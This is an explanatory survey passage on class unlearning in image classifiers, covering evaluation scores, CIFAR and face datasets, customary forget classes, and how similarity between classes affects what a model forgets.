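# Testing whether an image classifier has unlearned a class: CIFAR and face datasets, and the effect of similar classes

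## What class unlearning is and how it is scored

Class unlearning edits a trained classifier so that it behaves as if one class had not been in its training data. The classifier is a neural network that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "rocket" or "mushroom" in a dataset of objects, or a person's name in a dataset of faces. The class to be removed is called the forget class, and the others are the retained classes. Class unlearning is part of machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

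Much of the motive for unlearning is legal. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) begins with Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have businesses erase their personal data. Deleting the stored files is not enough, because an outsider with access to the model can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or reconstruct what a typical member of a class looks like. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) gives the case closest to class unlearning, in which a company has to remove one user's face from a face recognition model. Each person is a class in such a model, so removing one person means removing one class. For reasons besides privacy, *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) lists mislabelled, corrupted, outdated and harmful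 data, which an owner may want to remove from a model that otherwise works well.

### Why the reference is a retrained model

The obvious way to remove a class is to discard its images and train a new model from scratch on the rest. This retrained model has learnt nothing from the forget class, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field widely treats it as the gold standard. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid the time that retraining takes. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed one class from a 100-class classifier. Retraining took about 1,805 seconds, while their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), took about 120. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget class than to the whole training set. The time difference grows with larger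 models and more frequent unlearning requests, so researchers retrain only in experiments, where they compare the unlearned model with the retrained one.

An unlearned model should match one retrained without the removed images. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to argue against seeking the worst possible performance on those images. Suppose a classifier has a class of aeroplanes, and someone asks for the removal of all Boeing aircraft. A model trained without Boeings would still call most of them aeroplanes, because it was trained on other aeroplanes. A model that labels every Boeing a mushroom must still be recognising Boeings to get them so consistently wrong, and an observer could notice the pattern and infer what the owner had removed.

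### The scores

The forget set D_f holds the images in the full training set D that the request covers, and the retain set D_r holds the rest. After the edit, researchers run the model on test images not used in training and measure two accuracies. Forget accuracy, A_f, is the percentage of test images of the forget class that the model still labels correctly. Retain accuracy, A_r, is the same percentage for test images of the retained classes.

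Muizz and colleagues combine the two into a single distance, the gap to retraining:

Δ = |A_r − A_r(retrained)| + |A_f − A_f(retrained)|

Δ is measured in percentage points and is 0 when the edited model matches the retrained model on both accuracies. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model never predicts that class, so its forget accuracy is 0 and the second term is A_f. With several forget classes, Muizz and colleagues compute Δ for each and average the results.

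Accuracy records only whether the top label is right. A membership inference attack looks instead for signs that an image was in the training data. The usual version in this literature relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are: H = −Σ p_k log p_k, summed over the classes k. A model choosing among four classes that puts 97% on one and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17 (with natural logarithms), while one that puts 25% on each has about 1.39. Models tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so low entropy hints at membership. The attack has two steps:

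1. Fit a logistic regression that takes the entropy of a prediction and separates training images of the retained classes from test images.
2. Apply it to the training images of the forget class. The score is the percentage that it labels as members of the training data.

The target is again the retrained model's score, which need not be zero. Muizz and colleagues retrained models without one class and got average scores of 30.4% on CIFAR-10, 17.1% on CIFAR-20 and 7.2% on CIFAR-100. (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes; CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with 20 broader labels.) Presumably the models placed some images of the forget class in another class with high confidence, and the attack treated that confidence as evidence that the images had been in the training data. Gao and colleagues don't use the attack for class unlearning, because they want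 to know whether anyone can recover knowledge of the class, which is a separate question from whether single images were in the training data.

Researchers use several other scores less often. Activation distance is the average distance between the probabilities that the unlearned and the retrained model assign to the same forget images. Agreement is the share of forget-class test images to which both models give the same label. Relearn time is the number of passes over the data that the model needs to recognise the forget class again. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal features to see what information they still hold, even when the model's labels no longer show it.

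### Classes, subclasses and random samples

The same scores mean different things depending on what is being removed, and papers often report three kinds of removal side by side. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 fine classes into 20 superclasses of five each. Removing "rocket" from a model that uses the 100 fine labels is class removal, because the model should stop using that label. Removing the rocket images from a CIFAR-20 model, which predicts the superclasses, is subclass removal, because their label, "vehicles 2", still applies to the other four subclasses. Random-sample removal takes out scattered images from any class and leaves every label in place.

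A forget accuracy of zero is the right target when a whole class is removed but far too low when random images are removed, as the retrained models of Foster and colleagues show. When rockets were removed as a class of CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network, and the standard one in these tests) had a forget accuracy of 0%. When they were removed as a subclass in CIFAR-20, it had 10.74%, because it still classified some rockets as vehicles. When 100 random images were removed from CIFAR-10, it labelled 94.10% of them correctly, compared with 95.30% for the original model.

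The test images differ too. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for running such comparisons, tests class and subclass removal on held-out images of the removed label, which shows whether the forgetting extends beyond the training images. When a random sample is removed, it has no held-out counterpart, so the framework tests on the removed training images.

### Methods that recur

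Fine-tuning, the simplest method, continues training the original model on only the retained data. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to lose what they are no longer trained on. Nothing in the procedure directly penalises the model for recognising the forget class. How much the model forgets depends on the length and intensity of the training.

Random relabelling gives each forget image a randomly chosen wrong label and trains the model for a few more rounds on the altered dataset. Graves and colleagues introduced it as "Unlearning". Later papers call it "amnesiac", which can be confusing because Graves and colleagues used "Amnesiac Unlearning" for a different method that subtracts stored weight updates from the model.

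Bad Teacher, from Chundawat and colleagues, trains a student network that starts as a copy of the original model. The student learns to match the original model's probabilities on retained images and those of a randomly initialised network, called the incompetent teacher, on forget images. Its predictions on the forget class should then be close to random guesses, so a few per cent may still be correct.

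UNSIR, from Tarun and colleagues, works without any images of the forget class. It first freezes the model's weights and optimises noise to maximise the model's error when the noise is labelled as the forget class. It then trains the model for one pass, at a high learning rate, on this noise mixed with some retained images, which damages recognition of the forget class (the "impair" step). A second pass on retained images alone restores recognition of the other classes (the "repair" step).

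### A worked example: removing "rocket" from CIFAR-100

Foster and colleagues compared these methods with SSD in 2023, using a ResNet-18 and the class "rocket". The results are dated, and later papers report different figures for some of the same methods, but the comparison shows clearly how the scores behave. The Δ values below are calculated from the paper's accuracies and are in percentage points. All other figures are percentages.

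| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Δ | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 84.34 | 93.40 |
| Retrained | 72.83 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Random relabelling | 73.34 | 0 | 0.51 | 29.56 |
| Bad Teacher | 74.53 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 |
| SSD | 74.54 | 0 | 1.71 | 2.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.05 | 0 | 8.78 | 13.70 |
| UNSIR | 73.89 | 28.66 | 29.72 | 1.94 |

For the original model the sum is |76.27 − 72.83| + |80.90 − 0| = 3.44 + 80.90 = 84.34, nearly all of it because the model still recognises rockets. Fine-tuning removed the rockets completely, and its 8.78 points come entirely from lost retain accuracy. SSD also removed the rockets, but its 1.71 points come from a retain accuracy higher than the retrained model's, 74.54% against 72.83%, which Δ counts as an error. SSD would have got the same Δ with a retain accuracy of 71.12%.

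Whether a surplus deserves a penalty depends on its cause. It could be a trace of the removed data, which would be a real failure to match retraining. Here, however, the retrained model used as the reference looks low. It scored 3.44 points below the original, although dropping a class should if anything make the remaining task easier. When Muizz and colleagues used one recipe for the original and retrained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100, the retrained models scored slightly higher, at 77.71% against 77.31%. The retrained Vision Transformer in the 2023 paper also beat the original, at 90.07% against 88.88%. SSD scored 88.90% on that network, so its Δ of 1.17 comes from falling short of the retrained model. Part of SSD's 1.71 points on ResNet-18 therefore probably reflects how the reference model was trained. Small differences deserve little weight in any case, since the retrained ResNet-18's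 retain accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points.

The attack results in the last column can reverse the ranking by Δ. Random relabelling has the smallest Δ of any method, yet the attack classifies 29.56% of its forget images as training data, compared with 1.04% for the retrained model. SSD and UNSIR come much closer to the retrained model on this measure, although UNSIR still classifies more than a quarter of the rocket images correctly.

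Fine-tuning's results differ from paper to paper. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned on the retained classes of CIFAR-100, and their model had 53.2% forget accuracy and 74.08% retain accuracy. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto found that a fine-tuned ResNet made no errors on the forget class of a ten-class dataset, while the retrained model got every image in that class wrong.

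### How similar two classes are

Retain accuracy is an average over the retained classes, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose that unlearning one class of CIFAR-100 also reduces accuracy on one retained class from 80% to zero. Retain accuracy falls by 80/99, or about 0.8 points, which is less than the gap between SSD and the retrained model above. On CIFAR-10, which has nine retained classes, the same loss would lower retain accuracy by 8.9 points. Researchers study inter-class similarity, meaning how close two classes lie for a model, to find out which retained classes are at risk. A retained class that is highly similar to the forget class is a neighbouring class. Researchers measure similarity in three ways.

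The simplest measure of similarity between classes is whether they share a superclass. In CIFAR-100 the superclass "people" contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Chundawat and colleagues point to this as a hard case, because removing "baby" must not damage four classes that look much like it. This measure needs no model, but it gives only a yes or no, and it follows human categories, so "rocket" counts as similar to "lawn mower", which it hardly resembles.

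Cosine similarity measures, on a graded scale, how close a retained image is to the forget class. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, just before it chooses a label. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the forget class has average features (1, 0), a retained image at (0.8, 0.6) has similarity 0.8 to it and one at (0, 1) has similarity 0. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) scores each retained image against the average of the forget images, using the original model's features. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, 2026) instead uses features from DINOv2, a separate image encoder, and measures how much of a retained image's features lies along the main directions of the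 forget images. Its example of a close pair is tiger and lion. The two sets of features can give different results, since a classifier may sharply separate two animals that a general-purpose encoder places close together.

Confusion between two classes is based only on the model's mistakes. If the original model labels 12 out of 100 test images of "girl" as "woman", the confusion from girl to woman is 12%. The confusion from woman to girl may be different, say 5%, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Confusion also gives little information about similarity when a model is very accurate, because two classes can be close together in feature space and still produce almost no errors.

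## The datasets and which classes are removed

Most class-unlearning experiments use the CIFAR datasets or face datasets. Nearly all of these datasets come from image recognition research, so nobody chose their classes with unlearning in mind.

### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20

Alex Krizhevsky described CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in a 2009 technical report, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. Each dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images, so removing a class removes 10% of the training data. Some classes are obviously similar to another class (cat and dog, automobile and truck), while others, such as frog, have no obvious match.

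CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs as CIFAR-10, but divides them into 100 classes of 600 images each. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) uses the standard split of 500 training and 100 test images per class. Removing one class takes away 1% of the training data. With only 100 test images per class, each image changes the class's accuracy by a full percentage point. If a model recognises 80% of a class, its measured accuracy on 100 images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Testing two models on the same images removes part of this noise, but a drop of two or three points in one retained class of CIFAR-100 is still weak evidence of damage.

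CIFAR-20 labels the same photographs with 20 superclasses, so each class has 2,500 training images, or 5% of the data. The relabelling also changes how similar the classes are. Labelling a girl as a woman is an error in CIFAR-100, but in CIFAR-20 both belong to "people". The original ResNet-18 of Foster and colleagues accordingly had a higher retain accuracy on CIFAR-20 (82.69%, with "vehicles 2" as the forget class) than on CIFAR-100 (76.27%, with "rocket"), though partly because CIFAR-20 has fewer labels. Each CIFAR-20 class is also more varied than a CIFAR-100 class.

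### Rocket, mushroom, baby, lamp and sea

Five of the 100 fine classes turn up again and again as forget classes. Their superclasses, and the other members of each, are:

- Rocket belongs to "vehicles 2", with lawn mower, streetcar, tank and tractor.
- Mushroom belongs to "fruit and vegetables", with apple, orange, pear and sweet pepper.
- Baby belongs to "people", with boy, girl, man and woman.
- Lamp belongs to "household electrical devices", with clock, keyboard, telephone and television.
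- Sea belongs to "large natural outdoor scenes", with cloud, forest, mountain and plain.

Researchers came to remove the same classes by copying earlier papers. To test SSD, Foster and colleagues removed the classes that Chundawat and colleagues had removed for Bad Teacher: rocket and mushroom from CIFAR-100, the two superclasses that contain them from CIFAR-20, and rocket and sea as subclasses. The five classes usually removed are rocket, mushroom, sea, baby and lamp.

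The five customary classes come from different superclasses, and they also differ greatly in how well a model can classify them without having trained on them. Foster and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-20 model without sea images, and it still assigned 91.47% of the sea test images to the right superclass. A model retrained without rockets did so for only about 11% of the rocket images. Presumably the sea looks much like the plains and clouds that stayed in the training data, whereas a rocket looks little like a tractor. An average over the five classes therefore mixes very different tasks.

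Newer papers often choose the forget classes at random. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, and then remove the same classes with every method. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of other papers. Their original model recognised the single class they removed from CIFAR-100 only 67% of the time, compared with 77.79% for the other classes. Rocket, by contrast, was easier than average for Foster and colleagues' original model.

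Zhou and colleagues also remove 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100 at once. Removing more classes makes it more likely that similar ones are removed together. If 20 of the 100 classes are chosen at random, then on average 4 × 19/99, or about 0.8, of the four other classes in a removed class's superclass are also removed. Lost accuracy on those classes is intended, so it doesn't count as damage. Park and colleagues instead remove nine of the 100 classes in sequence, three in each of three rounds.

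A model's accuracy on the forget classes can depend heavily on which classes are drawn. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, because they considered CIFAR too easy to show much difference between methods. They drew four forget classes at random, three times, and published the class numbers. Before any unlearning, the standard deviation of the model's test accuracy across the three draws was 8.14 points on the forget classes and 0.16 points on the other 196.

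A fixed list makes papers easier to compare, but it also lets researchers tune their methods to the few classes on it. Random draws reduce that risk, though three draws are few when the classes vary this much. Testing the effect of similarity would require choosing classes by how similar they are to the rest, which neither practice does.

### Faces, with one class per person

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto were already removing faces in 2019, using a 2015 dataset called VGG-Face, according to Foster and colleagues. Foster and colleagues could no longer get access to VGG-Face in 2023, so they used Pins Face Recognition, a collection of 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities that its compiler gathered from Pinterest. It has an average of 167 photographs per person, including those kept for testing, which is about a third of the number of training images per class in CIFAR-100.

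Experiments on Pins also have customary forget classes. Foster and colleagues removed five people, identity numbers 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, one per experiment, and averaged the results. Andreou and colleagues removed Alex Lawther, Bill Gates, Danielle Panabaker, Hugh Jackman and Josh Radnor. These are probably the same five people, since the names are in alphabetical order and Andreou and colleagues matched their set-up to the earlier code. The evenly spaced numbers suggest that Foster and colleagues chose these people for convenience rather than for how closely they resemble others in the dataset.

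Andreou and colleagues use the same photographs for two quite different tests. They shrink the images to 32×32 pixels for a ResNet-18 that they train from scratch. Their Vision Transformer receives 224×224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels, and starts from a network that Google had already trained on general photographs.

Most other face experiments use parts of VGGFace2, a later and much larger dataset with about 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people. (The two names are easy to mix up, and Zhou and colleagues head their own VGGFace2 results "VGG-Face".) Researchers cut it down in different ways:

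- Kim, Lee and Woo (2023), in *Layer Attack Unlearning*, chose ten people at random, balanced by gender and apparently with more than 600 photographs each. They trained their networks from scratch.
- Zhou and colleagues chose 110 people with more than 500 photographs each, and used 400 per person for training. They trained a ResNet-18 on 100 of the people, fine-tuned it on the other ten, and then removed one of those ten.
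- Park and colleagues used 100 people, with anywhere from 87 to 843 photographs each.
- Fang and colleagues used 200 people with more than 500 photographs each, again with 400 per person for training, and removed one of them. The photographs are aligned, cropped to the face and 112×112 pixels in size.

Except for Park and colleagues' subset, these selections favour people with many photographs. VGGFace2 has an average of about 360 photographs per person, so a minimum of 500 leaves out most people with an ordinary number. Someone who asks a company to remove their face from a model may well have supplied only a few pictures, and these tests provide little evidence about that case.

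Fang and colleagues also use RAF-DB, a face dataset whose classes are emotions rather than people. It has 12,271 training photographs in seven classes, and they remove "fear". This is still class unlearning because it removes a label, but each class contains many people, and the classes differ only in expression.

Some datasets of other subjects also have classes that look alike. Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023), in *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, trained networks on CUB-200-2011, whose classes are bird species, and on Stanford Cars, whose classes are car models. Datasets like these can be used to study similar classes without the other peculiarities of face data.

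### MUFAC and MUCAC

Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, built two face datasets in which the model must forget a person but predicts something other than identity. They argue that class removal is often unrealistic, partly because a model's owner usually wants to keep its task unchanged.

MUFAC (Machine Unlearning for Facial Age Classifier) contains just over 13,000 photographs of faces, collected from participants in South Korea. The model sorts them into eight age groups, the youngest from birth to six years. Park and colleagues count 1,216 people in the dataset, with 8 to 24 photographs each, taken at different ages, so one person's photographs can fall under several labels. MUCAC (Machine Unlearning for Celebrity Attribute Classifier) has 30,000 photographs from CelebA, an older collection of celebrity faces. The model classifies each person as male or female,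 old or young, and smiling or not. The images in both datasets are 128×128 pixels.

Forgetting a person in these datasets is close to random-sample removal, except that the removed images share a face. A model that has never seen someone should still be able to estimate their age, so a forget accuracy of zero would be the wrong target. Choi and Na therefore keep a separate group of people out of training altogether. They then train an attack to distinguish photographs of the forgotten people from photographs of this unseen group, using the model's loss, which measures how far each prediction is from the correct label. If the attack's accuracy M is 0.5, it is only guessing. They combine M with the model's accuracy on its normal task:

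NoMUS = λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × (1 − 2|M − 0.5|)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of each part. With λ at one half, the original ResNet-18 scores 0.584 on MUFAC, with an accuracy of 59.51% and an M 0.214 away from 0.5. The retrained model has a lower accuracy, 48.80%, but scores 0.699 because its M is within 0.045 of 0.5.

NoMUS rises with a model's accuracy, whereas the gap to retraining measures how close the model is to the retrained one. On MUCAC, the original model scores 0.886, higher than the retrained model's 0.863, even though it has forgotten nobody. A high NoMUS score on MUCAC is therefore poor evidence of forgetting unless the reader also looks at the score's two parts separately.

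### What changes between CIFAR and faces

The table compares these datasets. The forget share is the share of the training data that belongs to one class, or to one person for MUFAC. It is an average where classes differ in size. The image counts for CIFAR, Tiny-ImageNet and the VGGFace2 subsets of 110 and 200 people include only training images.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | Forget share | Image size | Used by |
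|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% | 32×32 | Kim and colleagues, 2023; Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 2,500 | 5% | 32×32 | Foster and colleagues, 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 1% | 32×32 | Foster and colleagues, 2023; Zhou and colleagues, 2025; Park and colleagues, 2026 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 0.5% | 64×64 | Zhou and colleagues, 2025; Fang and colleagues, 2026 |
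| Pins Face Recognition | 105 | 167 on average | 0.95% | 32×32 or 224×224 | Foster and colleagues, 2023; Andreou and colleagues, 2026 |
| VGGFace2, 10 people | 10 | over 600 | about 10% | – | Kim and colleagues, 2023 |
| VGGFace2, 100 people | 100 | 87 to 843 | 1% | – | Park and colleagues, 2026 |
| VGGFace2, 110 people | 10, after training on the other 100 | 400 | 10% of the fine-tuning data | – | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
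| VGGFace2, 200 people | 200 | 400 | 0.5% | 112×112 | Fang and colleagues, 2026 |
| MUFAC | 8 age groups | 8 to 24 per person | about 0.1% | 128×128 | Choi and Na, 2023; Park and colleagues, 2026 |
| MUCAC | 3 yes-or-no attributes | 30,000 in all | – | 128×128 | Choi and Na, 2023 |

CIFAR-10 and Pins differ in more than the similarity of their classes. Pins has 105 classes instead of 10, about one-thirtieth as many images per class, and a forget share of just under 1% instead of 10%. If a method behaves differently on Pins, the likeness between faces is only one of several possible causes. Foster and colleagues used different SSD settings for Pins and gave the greater similarity between its classes as the reason, but the dataset alone cannot confirm that explanation.

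CIFAR-100 is a much closer match for Pins. The two have almost the same number of classes and the same forget share, and a ResNet-18 can take both at 32×32 pixels. The remaining differences are the similarity between classes and the number of images per class, which is far lower in Pins.

Some papers allow a closer comparison within their own experiments. Kim and colleagues train from scratch on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of VGGFace2, although each CIFAR-10 class has roughly eight times as many images. Park and colleagues have 100 classes in both CIFAR-100 and their face data. The CIFAR-100 classes are all the same size, however, while the person with the most photographs in the face data has nearly ten times as many as the person with the fewest. Fang and colleagues use datasets that are more similar in size. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 images each, and their face subset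 has 200 people with 400 images each. But they removed four classes from Tiny-ImageNet and only one from the face subset. They also used different networks, with a small transformer already trained on the much larger ImageNet for Tiny-ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for the faces.

Pretraining can matter as much as the numbers in the table. The CIFAR models of Zhou and colleagues are trained only on the dataset that contains the forget class, whereas their face model is first trained to tell 100 other people apart, before it is trained on the person it will later forget. Much of what the model uses to recognise that person probably comes from the other faces, so unlearning the person gives no reason to erase it.

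Comparing forget classes within one dataset avoids most of these problems. Whether baby or rocket is removed from a CIFAR-100 model, the number of classes, images per class, forget share, image size and pretraining stay the same. The model may still have learnt one class better than the other, but if removing one did more damage to the retained classes, that difference would be much easier to attribute to class similarity than a difference between CIFAR-10 and a face dataset.

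## The view that similar classes are harder to separate

One explanation for the differences between datasets is that the classes in some of them look more alike. This would make a person harder to remove from a face model than rockets are from a CIFAR-100 model, because every retained class is also a face. Within CIFAR-100, "girl" should be harder to remove than "rocket". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is less direct, because the experiments that varied similarity removed mislabelled or specially selected images rather than whole classes.

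Two groups cited class similarity to explain choices in their face experiments. Foster and colleagues used it to justify separate settings for Pins, which make SSD change fewer weights but shrink them more. Kim and colleagues call VGGFace2 a crucial dataset for testing unlearning "given the high similarity among classes". Both groups were making assumptions about faces that they did not set out to test. Kim and colleagues chose their ten people at random, so those people may not look especially alike.

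### How shared features cause the problem

Most of a classifier's layers compute features that many classes use, such as skin, hair or wheels, and only the last layer turns those features into a score for each label. A model recognises girls and women from nearly the same features, plus a few that tell the two apart. An unlearning method that weakens the features behind "girl" therefore also lowers the score for "woman" on photographs of women. If the method leaves the shared features intact to protect "woman", the model keeps much of its ability to recognise girls.

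For example, suppose every photograph of a girl has the features (1, 0) and every photograph of a woman has the features (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between the two classes is 0.8. An image's score for a label is the dot product of the image's features and the label's weights, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For simplicity, let each label's weights equal the features of its class. Each class then scores 1 on its own label before unlearning.

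Suppose that unlearning removes the "girl" direction from every image's features, here by setting the first number to zero. The score for girls on their own label falls to 0. The features for women become (0, 0.6), and their score falls from 1 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a cosine of c, the neighbour's score falls to 1 − c², so the damage grows with the square of the cosine.

A more cautious method might remove only a fraction s of that direction. The girls' score is then 1 − s and the women's is 1 − s × c². If the women's score must stay at or above 0.9, s can be at most 0.1/c². The table shows the results of both methods.

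| Cosine between the classes | Neighbour's score after full removal | Forget class's score if the neighbour must keep 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Forgetting a class and protecting its neighbour don't conflict at a cosine of 0.1. At 0.8, protecting the neighbour leaves the forget class with 84% of its score, and the model still labels every image of a girl correctly.

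A more precise edit than the one in the example would avoid the damage. It would remove only the part of the girls' features that the women do not share, (0.36, −0.48). The women's features have no component in that direction, so their score stays at 1. The girls' features become (0.64, 0.48), which scores 0.64 for "girl" and 0.8 for "woman", so the model now labels them as women. Forget accuracy is zero and retain accuracy is unchanged. However, most of the forget class's features remain, and the amount that remains grows with the cosine. At a cosine of 0.1, the leftover score for "girl" would be only 0.01. Similarity therefore need not reduce accuracy, provided that the method can find the direction in which the two classes differ. Training on retained images gives a method at least some information about that direction.

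Foster and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of weights. SSD measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which is roughly how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in that weight. The crudest approach would be to zero every weight that has any importance to the forget set. They reject it because many of those weights are also important to the retained data, so performance on that data would collapse. SSD instead changes a weight only if its importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the whole training set by a chosen factor.

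That rule is better at protecting features that many classes use than features that the forget class shares with a single neighbour. Suppose there are 100 classes of equal size, and a weight matters equally to the forget class and one neighbour but not at all to the other 98. Its average importance over the training set is one-fiftieth of its importance to the forget class. With the factor of ten that Foster and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, SSD would classify the weight as specialised and shrink it, even though the neighbour relies on it as much as the forget class does. A higher factor would protect more of these shared weights, so the stricter choice for faces makes sense if faces share features in small groups.

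Some methods leave the features that classes share unchanged. Layer Attack Unlearning, from Kim and colleagues, changes only the last layer. It finds a nearby class for each forget image by slightly shifting the image's features in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the last layer to give the image that class's label. Kim and colleagues chose nearby classes because they expect random or unrelated labels to do more harm to the rest of the model. A similar class can help a method like this, because the forget images need only a small change to get its label.

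### Swapping the labels of two classes

Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru (2022), in *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, varied the similarity of classes deliberately. Their interclass confusion test works as follows:

1. Choose two classes, such as cat and dog, and take some of the training images from both.
2. Swap the labels, so that these cats count as dogs and these dogs as cats.
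3. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the mislabelled images.
4. Unlearn the mislabelled images.
5. Count the cats that the model still labels as dogs and the dogs that it still labels as cats.

The forgetting score is the sum of those two counts, and lower is better. Goel and colleagues compute it on the mislabelled training images, to check whether the model still gives them the wrong labels, and on test images of the two classes, to check whether the confusion extends to new images. They also retrain a model without the mislabelled images as a reference.

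Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 swapped the labels of 4,000 cat and dog images, half of the training images in the two classes. (They kept 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, which leaves 4,000 per class.) They then unlearned the images by changing only the last 10 or the last 50 layers of a deep ResNet, either fine-tuning those layers on the correctly labelled data or resetting and retraining them.

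| Model | Mislabelled training images still confused (of 4,000) | Test images confused (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 | 335 |
| Last 10 layers trained from scratch | 1,165 | 352 |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 | 229 |
| Last 50 layers trained from scratch | 453 | 195 |
| Whole model retrained | 390 | 184 |

The result with ten new layers gives the most direct support for the shared-feature mechanism. Those layers were never trained on a wrong label, yet the model still confused 1,165 of the images, about three times as many as the retrained model. The excess must come from the earlier layers, which had learnt features that don't separate cats from dogs well. When Goel and colleagues replaced 50 layers, most of the excess disappeared.

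The ten CIFAR-10 classes were grouped into five pairs to test whether the choice of classes matters. In order of increasing similarity, the pairs were frog and horse, bird and ship, aeroplane and deer, automobile and truck, and cat and dog. The more similar the pair, the more images the models confused. After the last ten layers were fine-tuned, the models still confused 57 of the 4,000 mislabelled images in the frog and horse pair, compared with 1,226 in the cat and dog pair.

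Part of that increase arises because cats and dogs are harder to tell apart even without unlearning. The retrained model's count also rose, from 3 to 390. Subtracting that model's count leaves an excess of 54 images for frog and horse and 836 for cat and dog. The excess is still about 15 times as large for the similar pair, so ordinary confusion between cats and dogs cannot explain the whole increase.

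However, the original model may have confused the two pairs to different degrees before any unlearning. In a smaller run with 400 swapped labels, it confused 348 of the mislabelled cats and dogs but only 238 of the mislabelled frogs and horses. The difference was larger on test images, at 211 against 38. Presumably the correctly labelled frogs and horses made the wrong labels harder to learn. A method therefore has less confusion to undo for a dissimilar pair, which doesn't mean that the confusion is easier to undo.

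Goel and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-100, swapping 400 labels between maple tree and oak tree. Fine-tuning the last ten layers reduced the number of confused training images only from 395 to 325, a much smaller improvement than for cats and dogs. The retrained model confused 64. But CIFAR-100 also has far fewer images per class, and without results for a dissimilar pair of its classes, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to class similarity and how much to the smaller number of images.

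The larger difficulty in applying these results to class unlearning is that the two tasks have different goals. After a label swap, the model has to learn to distinguish cats from dogs again, and each cat labelled as a dog counts as a failure. After "cat" is removed, the model no longer has to distinguish them, and "dog" is a reasonable label for a cat. Goel and colleagues argue that to pass their test, a method must be able to learn as well as forget, but learning matters much less for class removal.

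Goel and colleagues' own class-removal experiment was far easier to pass. They removed all 4,000 training images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and trained the last ten layers from scratch. The resulting model labelled no training or test image of an aeroplane correctly, just like the retrained model. When they used fine-tuning instead, the model still labelled 195 of the training images and 34 of the 1,000 test images correctly. They removed only this one CIFAR-10 class, so we can't tell from this experiment whether "cat" would have been harder to remove. But the results do mean that the 1,226 confused cats and dogs are a poor guide to forget accuracy.

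### Forget images that lie close to retained ones

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured similarity directly in the model's features. They propose an entanglement score, which compares how spread out the forget and retained images are with how far apart the two groups lie:

ES = (V_r + V_f) / (½ × (|μ_r − μ|² + |μ_f − μ|²))

Here μ_r, μ_f and μ are the average features of the retained images, the forget images and all the training images. V_r is the average squared distance of the retained images from μ_r, and V_f is the same for the forget images and μ_f. All the features come from the original model, just before its last layer.

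In an example with one feature per image, two retained images have values of 1 and 3, and two forget images have values of 7 and 9. The group averages are 2 and 8, the overall average is 5, and each group has a spread of 1, so the score is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the forget images move to 3 and 5, their average falls to 4 and the overall average falls to 3. The score rises to 2/1 = 2 because the groups are now closer together relative to their spread.

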